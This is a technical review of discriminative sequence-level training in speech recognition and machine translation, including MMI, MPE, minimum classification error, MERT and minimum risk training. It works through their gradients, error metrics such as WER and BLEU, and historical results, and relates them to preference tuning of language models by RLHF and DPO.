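# Lessons for preference tuning from discriminative sequence training in speech recognition and machine translation

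## Background on likelihood training, error metrics and preference tuning

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. This stage compares whole answers, whereas earlier stages work one word at a time.

Long before preference tuning, researchers in automatic speech recognition, which turns recorded speech into text, began training systems to score the correct transcript above competing ones. This work dates from 1986, and machine translation researchers adopted the same approach from about 2002. Both fields encountered unstable training, overfitting to the error measure, and unwanted changes in output length, and both found remedies. Which of their lessons apply to preference tuning, and which depended on conditions that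 language models do not share? Answering this requires some background on what these systems compute, how they learn, and how people measure their errors.

### Hypotheses, scores and search

A speech recogniser turns a recording into a string of words, and a translation system turns a sentence in one language into a sentence in another. Both have an enormous number of possible outputs, which researchers call hypotheses. The model gives each hypothesis a score, and a search procedure looks for the one with the highest score.

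In current systems the score is a probability built up token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The probability of a sentence is the probability of its first token given the input, times the probability of its second token given the input and the first token, and so on. Software adds the logarithms of these probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying them. Each further token can only lower the total, which puts long sentences at a disadvantage. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a chapter of their textbook, that recognisers therefore normally include some correction for length. One such correction is to divide the log-probability by the length of the hypothesis.

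The search is hard because choosing the likeliest word at each step can miss the likeliest sequence. The same textbook's chapter *Machine Translation* shows this with a vocabulary of "yes", "ok" and an end marker. Choosing the likeliest word at each step gives "yes yes", with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. This method misses "ok ok", which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, because "ok" is less likely than "yes" as the first word. Beam search addresses this problem by keeping the k best partial hypotheses at every step. In this example k = 2 is enough; translation systems generally use between 5 and 10.

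The hypotheses that remain at the end of the search form an n-best list. Speech researchers often want more alternatives than a list can hold, so they store them in a lattice, a graph in which every path from start to finish is one hypothesis. Tang's university lecture *Discriminative Training* (2022) shows a lattice whose paths begin with "this" or "they" and end in "example", "sample" or "time". Lattices and n-best lists began as tools for search but also became the main source of wrong answers for training.

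Older speech recognisers scored a transcript with two models. An acoustic model gave the probability of the recording given the words, and a separate language model gave the probability of the words. This split affects what likelihood training can do.

### Likelihood training

The training data are recordings paired with human transcripts, or sentences paired with human translations. The human text is the correct output, called the reference. Likelihood training adjusts the model to make the references more probable.

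Likelihood training adjusts a neural network to reduce its cross-entropy loss. To compute this loss for a sentence, the software takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct next word in the reference, then adds up the results. If a model gives the three words of a reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5) = −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The loss would be zero if the model gave every correct word a probability of one. During training, the model normally receives the correct earlier words as context, not the words it would have produced itself, so it is not exposed to the consequences of its own mistakes.

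That sum has no terms for wrong hypotheses. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so raising the reference's probability lowers the total for the other outputs, but the loss does not depend on how that total is divided among them. Suppose two models both give the reference a probability of 0.4. In the first, thousands of other sentences share the remaining 0.6, none with more than 0.01, and a good search returns the reference. In the second, a single wrong sentence has the whole 0.6, and the search returns that sentence instead. The loss is −ln 0.4, about 0.92, for both models, and it would be the same whether the wrong sentence was gibberish or nearly correct.

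The gap was even wider for the older recognisers. Likelihood training raised the probability of the recording given the correct words, without necessarily lowering its probability given other words. For example, "see" and "send" begin with the same sound, so a better model of that sound can raise the score of both. Tang describes a choice between using data and computation to learn the distribution of the data and using them to learn the boundary between classes. In Tang's account, neither is better in general, but learning the boundary is better if the aim is prediction. A sequence-level objective targets the boundary by scoring whole hypotheses against one another, so that training takes the model's likely mistakes into account.

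### Word error rate

Speech researchers judge a recogniser by its word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. Software counts these errors after aligning the output with the reference in the way that needs the fewest edits.

Jurafsky and Martin calculate the WER for a line from a telephone call. The reference is "i um the phone is i left the portable phone upstairs last night", which has 13 words. The recogniser's output began "i got it to the fullest" and ended "form of stores last night". The best alignment contains six substitutions (including "stores" for "upstairs"), three insertions and one deletion. Ten errors over 13 reference words give a WER of 76.9%. WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

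Strong systems of around 2023–24 had a WER of 1.4% on cleanly recorded audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Human transcribers also make errors. NIST's *ASR Metrics*, a slide from the American standards institute that runs many of these evaluations, reports a WER of 10.3% for the human-made closed captions in one test collection.

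The measure weights all words equally, which is an obvious weakness. Omitting "Tuesday" counts no more than omitting "of". Researchers broadly agree that a weighted version would be better, but they have not found one that suits every use.

### BLEU and learned metrics

A sentence can have more than one correct translation, so counting edits against a single human translation would penalize a good translation that used different words. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues modeled their metric on WER but adapted it to allow for several references and legitimate differences in wording and word order.

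BLEU starts by computing the fraction of the hypothesis's single words that also occur in a reference, and the same fraction for its two-, three- and four-word sequences. A word counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference. This limit lowers the single-word fraction for "the" repeated seven times, scored against "the cat is on the mat", from 7/7 to 2/7. BLEU then combines the four fractions into a single number by taking their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product).

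A system can raise all four fractions by leaving out whatever it might get wrong. If the output is just "of the", both words and the word pair may well appear in a long reference. Papineni and colleagues therefore added a brevity penalty. If the total length of the hypotheses, c, is less than the total reference length, r, the score is multiplied by e^(1 − r/c). They added no penalty for long outputs because surplus words already lower the fractions.

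BLEU can score a truncated sentence far above a complete one that differs from the reference by a single word. The only reference is again "the cat is on the mat". The hypothesis "the cat is on the" lacks the last word, but everything it contains matches, so all four fractions are 1. The penalty is e^(1 − 6/5), which gives a BLEU of 0.82. The complete hypothesis "the cat sat on the mat" has fractions of 5/6, 3/5, 1/4 and 0/3. Because one fraction is zero, the geometric mean is zero, and so is BLEU.

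Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU to be computed, brevity penalty included, over a whole test set, where the fraction of matching n-grams should almost never be zero. They noted that scores on single sentences would often differ from human judgement. Scoring the whole test set is reasonable for evaluation but inconvenient for training, which usually needs a score for each sentence.

Even skilled human translations score far below 1 on BLEU, and scores computed with different numbers of references are not comparable. In the original experiments, one of two human translators scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four, while the best of three commercial programs scored 0.0930 against two. Most later papers multiply scores by 100, so 0.2571 would appear as 25.7. BLEU ranked the two translators and three programs in the same order as a panel of native English speakers did,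 which is encouraging, though five is a small number of systems to rank.

BLEU gives no credit for a good paraphrase, and learned metrics such as COMET and BLEURT are designed to fix this. Each uses a neural network trained on human-rated translations to predict the rating from the reference and the hypothesis. According to *Machine Translation*, the predictions correlate highly with human ratings. Unlike WER or BLEU, however, a learned metric is itself a trained model, and it can be wrong in ways that nobody can identify by inspecting a formula.

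### Preference tuning

Language models also start with likelihood training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes next, people write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on those answers with the same cross-entropy loss (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Post-training*). The model receives no examples of bad answers, so supervised fine-tuning has the blind spot described above.

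Human comparisons fill that gap. One example in the same chapter compares two answers to the question of what malaria is. The preferred answer cites a public-health page and describes a serious disease that mosquitoes spread, while the rejected answer is "I don't know what malaria is." Much of the appeal of comparisons is that a person can judge which answer is better without being able to write it. Developers use these comparisons in two main ways.

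The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and used these for supervised fine-tuning. For about 33,000 more prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst. The team then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two outputs a contractor would prefer. It gives each output a score, and a larger gap between two scores means a more confident prediction. In the last step, the language model generated outputs for 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring outputs more probable.

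The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to that of the original GPT-3, which was the same size, about 85% of the time. They even preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The reward model was trained on preferences from the same pool of contractors, which might have inflated the result, but contractors who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate.

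RLHF normally includes a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The reward model is a noisy approximation of human judgement, and the comparison dataset is small compared with the pretraining text. Jurafsky and Martin warn that without the penalty, a model will typically lose what it learned in pretraining as training increases its reward.

The second way, direct preference optimization (DPO), does not use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the probabilities the model gave them before this stage. In its basic form, DPO does not require the model to generate new answers during training. It keeps two networks in memory instead of the four that the usual form of RLHF requires.

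RLHF and DPO remain standard. *Fine-tuning and Alignment*, a March lecture by Heintz (2026), places preference training by RLHF, DPO or a related method after supervised fine-tuning and before a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with strong reward signals. The October edition of *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook by Xiao and Zhu (2026), still covers alignment through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO.

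The word "reference" has different meanings in the two literatures. In speech recognition and translation, it means a human transcript or translation that counts as correct. In papers on preference tuning, the "reference policy" is a frozen copy of a model, and the penalty in RLHF measures drift from that copy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that in practice this is the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. From here on, "reference" means only the human text, and "starting model" means the model as it stood before sequence-level or preference training began.

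Speech recognisers are trained on transcripts that are supposed to be correct, but preference tuning often has no such reference. The preferred answer in a comparison only has to be better than the other one, and both may be poor.

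## How speech recognition and machine translation left likelihood training

In 1983 Nádas proved that, under certain assumptions, likelihood training produces the best possible recogniser. Normandin (1991) recounts this result in *Hidden Markov Models, Maximum Mutual Information Estimation, and the Speech Recognition Problem*, then argues that the assumptions always fail in practice. The two most important assumptions are that real speech has the statistics the model attributes to it and that the training data is unlimited. Much of the later history can be read as a series of tests of what happens when one or the other fails.

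### A proof that needs a correct model

A few research groups began modelling speech sounds with hidden Markov models in the 1970s, and most of the field followed during the 1980s. Such a model treats a word as a chain of states. Each state has its own probability distribution, from which it produces slices of sound about a hundredth of a second long. Once the states are fixed, the model treats every slice as independent of the one before it. But in real speech, neighbouring slices resemble each other because the tongue and lips move smoothly. The models still worked very well, and Normandin found it somewhat surprising that they worked at all.

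When a model is wrong, the parameters that maximise likelihood may not be the most accurate ones. Suppose a recogniser uses a single measurement to tell word A from word B. Word B always measures 1, while word A measures 0 80% of the time and −10 otherwise. The model gives each word one bell curve of the same fixed width, and the recogniser picks the word whose curve has the nearer centre. Likelihood training puts each centre at the average of that word's data, which is −2 for A and 1 for B. A measurement of 0 is then closer to B's centre, so the recogniser gets 80% of the A's wrong. Moving A's centre to 0 makes the training data less probable but removes every error. Likelihood training would also remove every error if the model were richer and gave A two narrow curves, one at 0 and one at −10.

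In 1986 Bahl, Brown, de Souza and Mercer at IBM proposed maximum mutual information (MMI) training, which could make such corrections. It raises the probability of the correct words given the recording, relative to all the other words the recogniser might have chosen. According to Normandin, MMI cut errors by 18% in a system that had a 2,000-word vocabulary, was trained on the speaker's voice and recognised words spoken one at a time.

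Some early evidence suggests that the gain did come from compensating for a faulty model. In 1987 Brown found that MMI helped to distinguish the "e-set", the spoken letters that rhyme with "e", but made results worse when the model used discrete distributions. These are tables of probabilities that assume nothing about the shape of the data, so Brown concluded that MMI had no false assumption to compensate for. But a year later Merialdo reported success with discrete models on speech sounds in continuous speech, so that explanation cannot be complete.

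Artificial problems with known answers were no more decisive. In some, MMI reached the best possible classifier even though the model was wrong, and likelihood training did not. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues built others in which both methods failed and a third succeeded. Normandin thought the most convincing case for MMI would probably have to come from experiments on speech, which seems right.

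### From isolated words to telephone calls

For more than a decade those experiments stayed mostly small. Likelihood training had a fast algorithm that needed only a few passes through the data, whereas MMI at first relied on slow gradient descent. MMI also needed the combined probability of all competing word sequences. This is manageable when the vocabulary is a handful of digits, but with tens of thousands of words it could mean recognising the whole training set again in every round. Normandin wrote that many researchers thought the likely improvement was not worth the trouble.

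Lattices made the computation practical because researchers could generate them once, with a likelihood-trained model, and reuse them in every round. The method was still slow. Povey and Woodland reported in *Improved Discriminative Training Techniques for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition* (2001) that, on a 550 MHz Pentium III, generating word lattices for an hour of telephone speech took about five hours, and marking the speech sounds in them took another two. Each round of MMI then took 0.4 hours, compared with 0.07 hours for a round of likelihood training.

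Another obstacle was that MMI often reduced errors far more on the training recordings than on new ones, and the gap widened as models grew. Researchers therefore tended to see discriminative training, which covers methods that train against competing answers, as a way of getting more out of small models. Woodland and Povey set out to challenge that view in *Large Scale Discriminative Training for Speech Recognition* (2000). Two years later, in *Minimum Phone Error and I-Smoothing for Improved Discriminative Training*, they wrote that people had believed "until recently" that these methods do not reduce error on the hardest large-vocabulary tasks when the models have very many parameters.

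On telephone speech, MMI training did not improve the most complex models unless Povey and Woodland made two changes that exposed training to more competing hypotheses. They weakened the language model during training and scaled down the acoustic scores so that no single hypothesis dominated. With both changes, MMI improved even their best models.

In their 2001 tests on newspaper text read aloud, MMI helped less when the model was more flexible. Each state's distribution was a mixture of bell curves, or Gaussians, and a state with more of them could fit more complicated data. With one Gaussian per state, MMI lowered the average word error rate on two test sets from 14.6% to 12.3%, a relative reduction of 16.3%. The relative reduction was about 14% with two Gaussians and 9% with four. With twelve, which gave the best likelihood-trained model, the error rate fell from 9.6% to 9.1%, a relative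 reduction of 5.5%. We would expect this pattern from the toy example, since a model that can fit the data more closely leaves less for the new objective to correct.

Telephone conversations were much harder to recognize, and the gains on them did not simply shrink as the baseline improved. Woodland and Povey trained four models on different amounts of speech. The table gives the models' word error rates on one test set after likelihood training and after two further rounds of MMI.

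| Training speech | Gaussians per hour of speech | WER, likelihood | WER, MMI | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 hours, larger model | 2,060 | 50.6% | 49.9% | 0.7 |
| 18 hours, smaller model | 1,030 | 51.5% | 49.8% | 1.7 |
| 68 hours | 1,090 | 46.0% | 43.7% | 2.3 |
| 265 hours | 370 | 44.4% | 41.8% | 2.6 |

The best baseline gained the most, probably more because it had the most speech per Gaussian than because of its quality. MMI has to learn the boundaries between words, and with too little data it overfits the training recordings. A bigger corpus reduces overfitting but doesn't make the hidden Markov model describe speech more accurately, so the fault that MMI corrects remains. The difference in gains between smaller and larger corpora was wider in the 2001 experiments, which used four rounds of training and a refined procedure. The average reduction was 2.3 points with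 68 hours of speech and 3.2 points with 265.

Cambridge used MMI-trained models in its entry for NIST's March 2000 evaluation of telephone transcription. The entry had an error rate of 25.4%, the lowest in the evaluation by a statistically significant margin. It combined several kinds of model and included many other changes, but Woodland and Povey credited MMI with the greatest benefit of these.

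In 2002 the same two researchers moved from maximising the probability of the whole correct transcript to maximising the expected number of correctly recognised speech sounds, or phones, which is closer to the error rate. With the full 265 hours, this minimum phone error (MPE) training gave a word error rate of 40.8% on the 1998 evaluation data, compared with 41.8% for MMI and 45.6% for likelihood training. MPE worked only with a pull towards the likelihood statistics. Without it, the error rate on new speech in the 68-hour experiments rose above that of the likelihood-trained model.

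### Neural networks start the argument again

Around 2010, neural networks began to replace the Gaussian models. A network took a few neighbouring slices of sound, one for each hundredth of a second, and predicted the hidden Markov state of the middle one. Researchers trained it with cross-entropy on individual slices, although the field had spent years learning to score whole sentences. They soon went back to scoring whole sentences, because the lattice software written for Gaussian models also worked for networks.

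*Sequence-discriminative training of deep neural networks* (Veselý, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2013) compares four sequence-level objectives on 300 hours of telephone speech, each applied to a network already trained with cross-entropy. The objectives performed similarly, lowering word error rates by 7 to 9% on average. On one test set, the best of them lowered the network's error rate from 20.0% to 18.4%, a relative gain of 8%. On the same recordings, a sequence-level objective had lowered the older Gaussian system's error rate from 28.8% to 25.8%, or about 10%. The relative gain was therefore only slightly smaller for the network, even though changing the model had already removed almost a third of the errors. But changing the model reduced errors far more than changing the objective did, since the network with cross-entropy alone beat the Gaussian system with sequence-level training by almost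 six points.

At this point, sequence-level training still followed a first stage of cross-entropy training. *Purely sequence-trained neural networks for ASR based on lattice-free MMI* (Povey, Peddinti and colleagues, 2016) removed that first stage. It replaced the separate lattice for each recording with one compact graph of possible sequences of speech sounds, shared by all recordings. The graph was small enough for graphics processors to sum over all its paths, so training could start from a random network, without an earlier model to produce lattices. Cross-entropy remained as a small extra term to limit overfitting. The reported gains were about 11.5% over cross-entropy training and 8% over cross-entropy followed by the older sequence-level training.

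Those figures reflect more than the change of objective. On telephone speech, a network trained with cross-entropy had a word error rate of 18.2%, and adding the older second stage of training lowered that to 16.9%. Lattice-free MMI reached 16.1% with the same network layout and fewer parameters. Redesigning the layout lowered the rate to 15.5%, so the redesign accounted for roughly half of the advantage over the older method. The gain also varied by task. On recorded TED talks, the new method scored 11.2% and the old one 11.3%, even though Povey and colleagues had cleaned up the training transcripts for the new method.

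The gains also shrank as the networks got stronger. The network in the comparison above took a fixed window of sound as input, and its error rate fell by 15%, from 18.2% to 15.5%. For recurrent networks, which carry information forward through the recording, the error rate started at 16.5% and fell by about 5%. For recurrent networks that process the recording in both directions, it fell by less than 3%, from 14.9% to 14.5%. All three used the same 300 hours of speech, so differences in data cannot explain the shrinking gains.

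### End-to-end recognisers return to likelihood

Current recognisers have largely dropped the hidden Markov model in favour of end-to-end designs, in which a single network maps the recording to text. In an attention-based encoder-decoder, one part of the network encodes the recording and another writes the transcript token by token. A transducer goes through the recording in order, and at each step it either emits a token or moves forward.

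*Integrating Lattice-Free MMI into End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports that both designs are generally trained with cross-entropy or a closely related loss. These losses raise the probability of the correct transcript without comparing it with competing hypotheses. In that sense, speech recognition had returned to likelihood training.

Speech recognition had not returned to the likelihood training of 1986, though. The old acoustic models learned the probability of the recording given the words, while an end-to-end recogniser learns the probability of the words given the recording from the start, with ordinary cross-entropy. Woodland and Povey point out that MMI amounts to learning this second probability too, as long as the language model stays fixed. The design of the network therefore now provides part of what the IBM group needed a new objective to achieve.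 One remaining difference can still matter, which is that an encoder-decoder makes the probabilities add to one at every token, while MMI does so only over whole sequences.

Tian and colleagues tested whether a sequence-level objective would still help such a system. They tried two on Mandarin speech, counting wrong characters instead of wrong words. The first was minimum risk training, which lowers the expected number of errors over hypotheses that the model produces. It barely changed the error rate on a standard test set, where the encoder-decoder went from 4.71% to 4.70% and the transducer from 4.84% to 4.88%. On a larger corpus, both got slightly worse.

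Their explanation was that the models had already fitted the training data. Error on the training recordings was below 0.5%, and the correct transcript held nearly all of the probability, so there were hardly any mistakes left to learn from. The transducer's error on the test set was more than ten times higher. Earlier studies had consistently found improvements from minimum risk training, so this result does not show that the method fails in general. But the method needs a model that still makes mistakes on its training data, a condition that the Gaussian systems always met and a large network may not.

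The second objective was lattice-free MMI. Tian and colleagues added it to the usual losses and also used it to help choose the output. The method worked at every scale they tried. The table compares the usual training with the best variant of their method, both with an external language model.

| Training speech | Encoder-decoder, character error | Transducer, character error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 9.59% → 8.47% (12% lower) | 11.86% → 9.53% (20% lower) |
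| 178 hours | 4.71% → 4.45% (6% lower) | 4.84% → 4.10% (15% lower) |
| 1,000 hours | 5.29% → 5.15% (3% lower) | 5.58% → 5.02% (10% lower) |
| 14,300 hours | 11.01% → 10.59% (4% lower) | 10.35% → 9.73% (6% lower) |

Only the first two rows share a test set, so only the percentages can be compared across all rows. Some of the gain comes from how the output is chosen. For the transducer with 178 hours, the new training alone accounts for the drop from 4.84% to 4.37%, and the rest of the gain comes from using MMI scores during the search.

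Gains were smaller on the larger corpora here, whereas in 2000 more data had gone with larger gains. The two conditions in the old proof may explain the difference. A hidden Markov model's assumptions stay wrong however much speech researchers collect, and extra speech only made MMI more reliable at correcting for them. A large network makes far weaker assumptions, so more data brings likelihood training closer to the best recogniser. If that is right, sequence-level training now mostly makes up for a shortage of data. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from four corpora with different test sets, and there was still some gain at 14,300 hours.

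### Translation takes the same road later

Early statistical translation systems had two parts, as the old recognisers did, with a translation model alongside a language model. In 2002 Och and Ney proposed a more flexible system that computes several scores, called features, for each candidate translation and takes their weighted sum. Training sets the weights to make good translations more probable relative to the system's other candidates.

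Translation researchers were increasingly reporting BLEU rather than probability when, in 2003, Och introduced minimum error rate training (MERT), which searches directly for the weights whose top-scoring translations do best on the metric. It became the usual way to tune a translation system. However, MERT set only a dozen or so weights. The millions of values in the phrase translation tables still came from counts in the training text, so most of the system's parameters were still trained by likelihood.

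MERT was limited to a small number of weights because it searches along one direction at a time, which becomes unreliable when there are many. Researchers wanted thousands of features, such as one for each common word pair or each type of reordering. From the late 2000s they turned to MIRA, which adjusts the weights sentence by sentence until better translations outscore worse ones by a sufficient margin. Pairwise ranking optimization (PRO) followed in 2011 and tuned the weights by predicting which of two candidate translations has the higher metric score. This is close to preference tuning, except that the judgements come from an automatic metric.

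Neural translation then replaced the features and most of this machinery with a single network that produced the translation word by word. Its developers trained it with cross-entropy. The objections to likelihood training in 1986 had concerned false assumptions about the data, but by 2015 Ranzato and colleagues had raised two different ones. First, the network never has to continue from its own mistakes during training, a gap they called exposure bias. Second, cross-entropy scores one word at a time, while users judge whole sentences and metrics score them. Their method, MIXER, combined cross-entropy with reinforcement learning on the network's own output.

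Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) addressed both complaints in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* with an older idea from statistical translation. They sampled up to 100 translations of each source sentence from the network, whereas MIXER used one sample at a time. They then scored each translation against the reference with a sentence-level version of BLEU and adjusted the network to improve the expected score.

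On Chinese–English, minimum risk training raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points across five test sets, with the 2003 set going from 33.73 to 40.93. Longer training cannot explain the gains, because the likelihood-trained network had peaked after about 20 hours and was getting worse, and minimum risk training started from its best version. The likelihood-trained network was barely ahead of Moses, an older phrase-based system tuned on the metric with MERT. It led Moses by only one to three points on four of the sets and trailed it on the fifth.

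The improvement was modest for other language pairs, at 1.4 points for English–French and 1.6 for English–German. Shen and colleagues guessed at two reasons: the Chinese–English data had four references per sentence for scoring while the European data had only one, and Chinese is further from English than French or German is. The different numbers of references also make it hard to account for the strength of the baseline in this comparison.

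When the same metric is used for both training and testing, the results need an independent check. Two people compared 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations without knowing which system had produced which. They preferred the output of minimum risk training in about 54% of cases and that of likelihood training in about 23%, with the rest tied. This supports the finding that minimum risk training produced better translations, but the sample is too small to show whether the seven-point BLEU gain was a large improvement for readers.

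Translation has since also moved away from pure likelihood training through general-purpose language models, because preference tuning is a standard stage in their development. A chatbot used for translation has therefore usually been trained on people's comparisons of whole answers, although those people may never have judged a translation.

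## The training objectives, from mutual information to pairwise preferences

Each objective in this history is a formula built from the scores that a model gives to competing hypotheses. The formulas look very different, partly because researchers in three fields used three notations. The real differences are in which scores training raises, which it lowers and by how much. In a common notation, the gradients of the speech objectives have the same form, and DPO uses the same loss as a translation method from 2011.

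### Scores, probabilities and gradients

For a given input, a model gives each hypothesis y a log-score s(y). The probability of y among its competitors is

P(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(y′))

where the sum covers every competing hypothesis y′, including y itself. In a neural translation system or a language model, s(y) is the log-probability that the network builds up token by token. In an older recogniser it combines two models:

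s(y) = κ × log p(recording | y) + log p(y)

The first term comes from the acoustic model and the second from the language model. The constant κ compensates for the overconfidence of hidden Markov models, which multiply the probabilities of hundreds of slices of sound as if they were independent. *Penalty Function Maximization for Large Margin HMM Training* (Saon and Povey, 2008) gives 1/15 as an example. With that value, an acoustic gap of 30 between two hypotheses shrinks to 2, and the odds between them, about ten trillion to one before scaling, become about seven to one.

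The gradient of an objective with respect to the score s(y) is the rate at which the objective changes as s(y) increases. Training pushes the score up when the gradient is positive and down when it is negative, and pushes harder when the gradient is larger in magnitude. All gradients below are for quantities to maximise, so the sign of any loss is reversed.

One small example illustrates most of the objectives. A recogniser has three hypotheses for a recording that contains four speech sounds. Hypothesis A, the reference, has all four right, B has three and C has one, so their accuracies are 4, 3 and 1. The model currently gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

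### MMI and the difference between two sets of statistics

MMI maximises the log-probability of the reference:

log P(ref) = s(ref) − log Σ exp(s(y))

Likelihood training of an old acoustic model maximises only the first term, which raises the score of A without lowering the scores of B or C. The second term, the logarithm of the denominator in P(ref), lowers the competitors' scores. The gradient is 1 − P(ref) on the reference and −P(y) on every other hypothesis y. In the example, these are +0.50 for A, −0.30 for B and −0.20 for C. They add up to zero, so MMI only moves scores relative to one another. As P(ref) approaches 1, all the gradients approach zero.

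A recogniser has no separate parameter for each hypothesis, however. Its hypotheses are paths through the same stock of hidden Markov states, so the software has to turn gradients on hypotheses into gradients on states. Write γ_num(i, t) for the probability of being in state i at time t according to the reference transcript, and γ_den(i, t) for the same probability averaged over all the competing hypotheses. The gradient on the acoustic log-probability of state i at time t is then

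κ × [γ_num(i, t) − γ_den(i, t)]

Researchers call the two γ terms the numerator and denominator statistics. Suppose A and B pass through the same state at some moment while C passes through another. For the shared state, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the difference is +0.2 before scaling by κ. For C's state, the difference is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. So although MMI lowers B as a whole, it still raises the parts of B that agree with the reference. Where all three hypotheses agree, the difference is zero and training changes nothing.

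The textbook chapter *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training* shows that the gradients of the other speech objectives also have this form and differ only in how the two γ terms are computed. The form stayed the same when neural networks replaced Gaussians. A network's last step turns raw outputs into state probabilities, and the gradient with respect to those raw outputs is the same difference. Ordinary cross-entropy on single slices of sound has a similar gradient. The formulas in Veselý and colleagues show that it also subtracts a probability from an indicator of the correct state, but that probability is the network's own guess for the slice, whereas MMI uses one that takes the whole sentence into account. Because the gradient kept its form, laboratories could reuse their lattice software when they adopted networks.

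### Minimum classification error

Because MMI maximises a logarithm, an utterance whose reference has almost no probability can strongly influence the objective. Macherey (2010), in *Discriminative Training and Acoustic Modeling for Automatic Speech Recognition*, points out that MMI can concentrate on such outliers. Some will be hard but useful examples, and others will be recordings with the wrong transcript.

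Minimum classification error training, which dates from 1992, limits their influence. It first measures how far the reference is ahead of all its competitors combined:

d = s(ref) − log Σ exp(s(y)), with the sum over wrong hypotheses only

It then minimises 1 / (1 + exp(2ρd)), a smooth version of a sentence error count, where d measures how far the reference scores ahead of the wrong hypotheses. The loss is near 0 when the reference is well ahead and near 1 when it is well behind, and the constant ρ sets how sharply the loss changes in between. Training raises the reference's score and lowers each wrong hypothesis's score in proportion to its share of the wrong hypotheses' total probability. The gradient is largest when d is near zero, where a small change could turn an error into a correct sentence.

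With ρ = ½ the loss is 1 − P(ref), so training maximises the probability of the reference, whereas MMI maximises its logarithm. Each gradient is then the MMI gradient multiplied by P(ref). In the example the gradients are +0.25, −0.15 and −0.10, half the MMI values. For a mistyped transcript with a probability of 0.001, the gradient for the reference is about 0.001, compared with 0.999 under MMI. A correct transcript with a probability of 0.001 gets the same small gradient, because the gradient depends only on the transcript's probability and not on whether it is correct.

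### Expected accuracy over phones, words and states

MMI and minimum classification error both divide hypotheses into right and wrong. MPE gives partial credit. Write acc(y) for the accuracy of hypothesis y. The objective is the expected accuracy:

Σ P(y) × acc(y)

In the example it is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.1. The gradient on s(y) is

P(y) × [acc(y) − mean]

where the mean is the expected accuracy itself. Training raises hypotheses that are better than the model's current average and lowers those that are worse. This gives 0.5 × 0.9 = +0.45 for A, 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.03 for B and 0.2 × (−2.1) = −0.42 for C.

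To fit this into the software for MMI, Povey and Woodland sort the pieces of the lattice, each usually one speech sound with a start and end time, into two groups. For each piece, the software takes the average accuracy of the paths that use it and subtracts the average accuracy of all paths in the lattice. If the difference is positive, the weighted difference goes into the numerator statistics. Otherwise, its absolute value goes into the denominator statistics. The rest of the update is the same as for MMI.

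Counting errors exactly would require a separate alignment for every path, and a lattice has far too many paths for that, so Povey and Woodland use a local estimate. For each sound in a hypothesis, they find a reference sound that overlaps it in time and measure e, the fraction of the reference sound that the hypothesis sound covers. The credit is −1 + 2e if the two sounds are the same and −1 + e if they differ. If several reference sounds overlap the hypothesis sound, they use the one that gives the highest credit. With full overlap, a correct sound therefore gets 1 and a substituted sound gets 0. A sound that overlaps nothing is treated as an insertion and gets −1.

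Minimum word error training is the same objective with words in place of sounds. The state-level variant, usually called sMBR (state-level minimum Bayes risk), counts the slices of sound for which a hypothesis is in the correct hidden Markov state. In Povey and Woodland's experiments with 68 hours of telephone speech, word-level training gave fewer errors on the training recordings than MPE with the same smoothing. On new speech, the word error rate was 43.3% for word-level training and 43.1% for MPE, even though the word-level objective is closest to the measure that researchers report. The choice of objective also made little difference in the neural-network comparison by Veselý and colleagues.

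Macherey fits this whole family into a single formula:

f( log [ Σ P(y) × gain(y) / Σ P(y) ] )

The gain determines which hypotheses get credit, the lower sum covers the competing hypotheses, and f transforms the result. For MMI, the gain is 1 for the reference and 0 for every other hypothesis, the lower sum includes all hypotheses, and f is the identity. For MPE, the gain is the accuracy and f is the exponential, which cancels the logarithm. For minimum classification error, the lower sum leaves out the reference and f is the smooth error count with its sign reversed. Because all the criteria were in one program, Macherey could compare them fairly. Minimum classification error did about as well as MPE or better, although researchers had by then largely settled on MPE for large vocabularies.

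### Boosted MMI and the margin

Boosted MMI changes one thing in MMI. It makes competitors look more probable in the denominator when they contain more errors:

log [ exp(s(ref)) / Σ exp(s(y) − b × acc(y)) ]

The constant b is typically 0.5. Subtracting b × acc(y) lowers the scores of accurate hypotheses the most, which raises inaccurate ones relative to them. The gradient is the same as for MMI except that boosted probabilities replace P(y) in the denominator statistics. In the example, multiplying 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by exp(−2), exp(−1.5) and exp(−0.5) and normalizing gives 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47. The gradients are +0.74 for A, −0.26 for B and −0.47 for C. C now has the most negative gradient, even though the model assigns it the lowest probability of the three.

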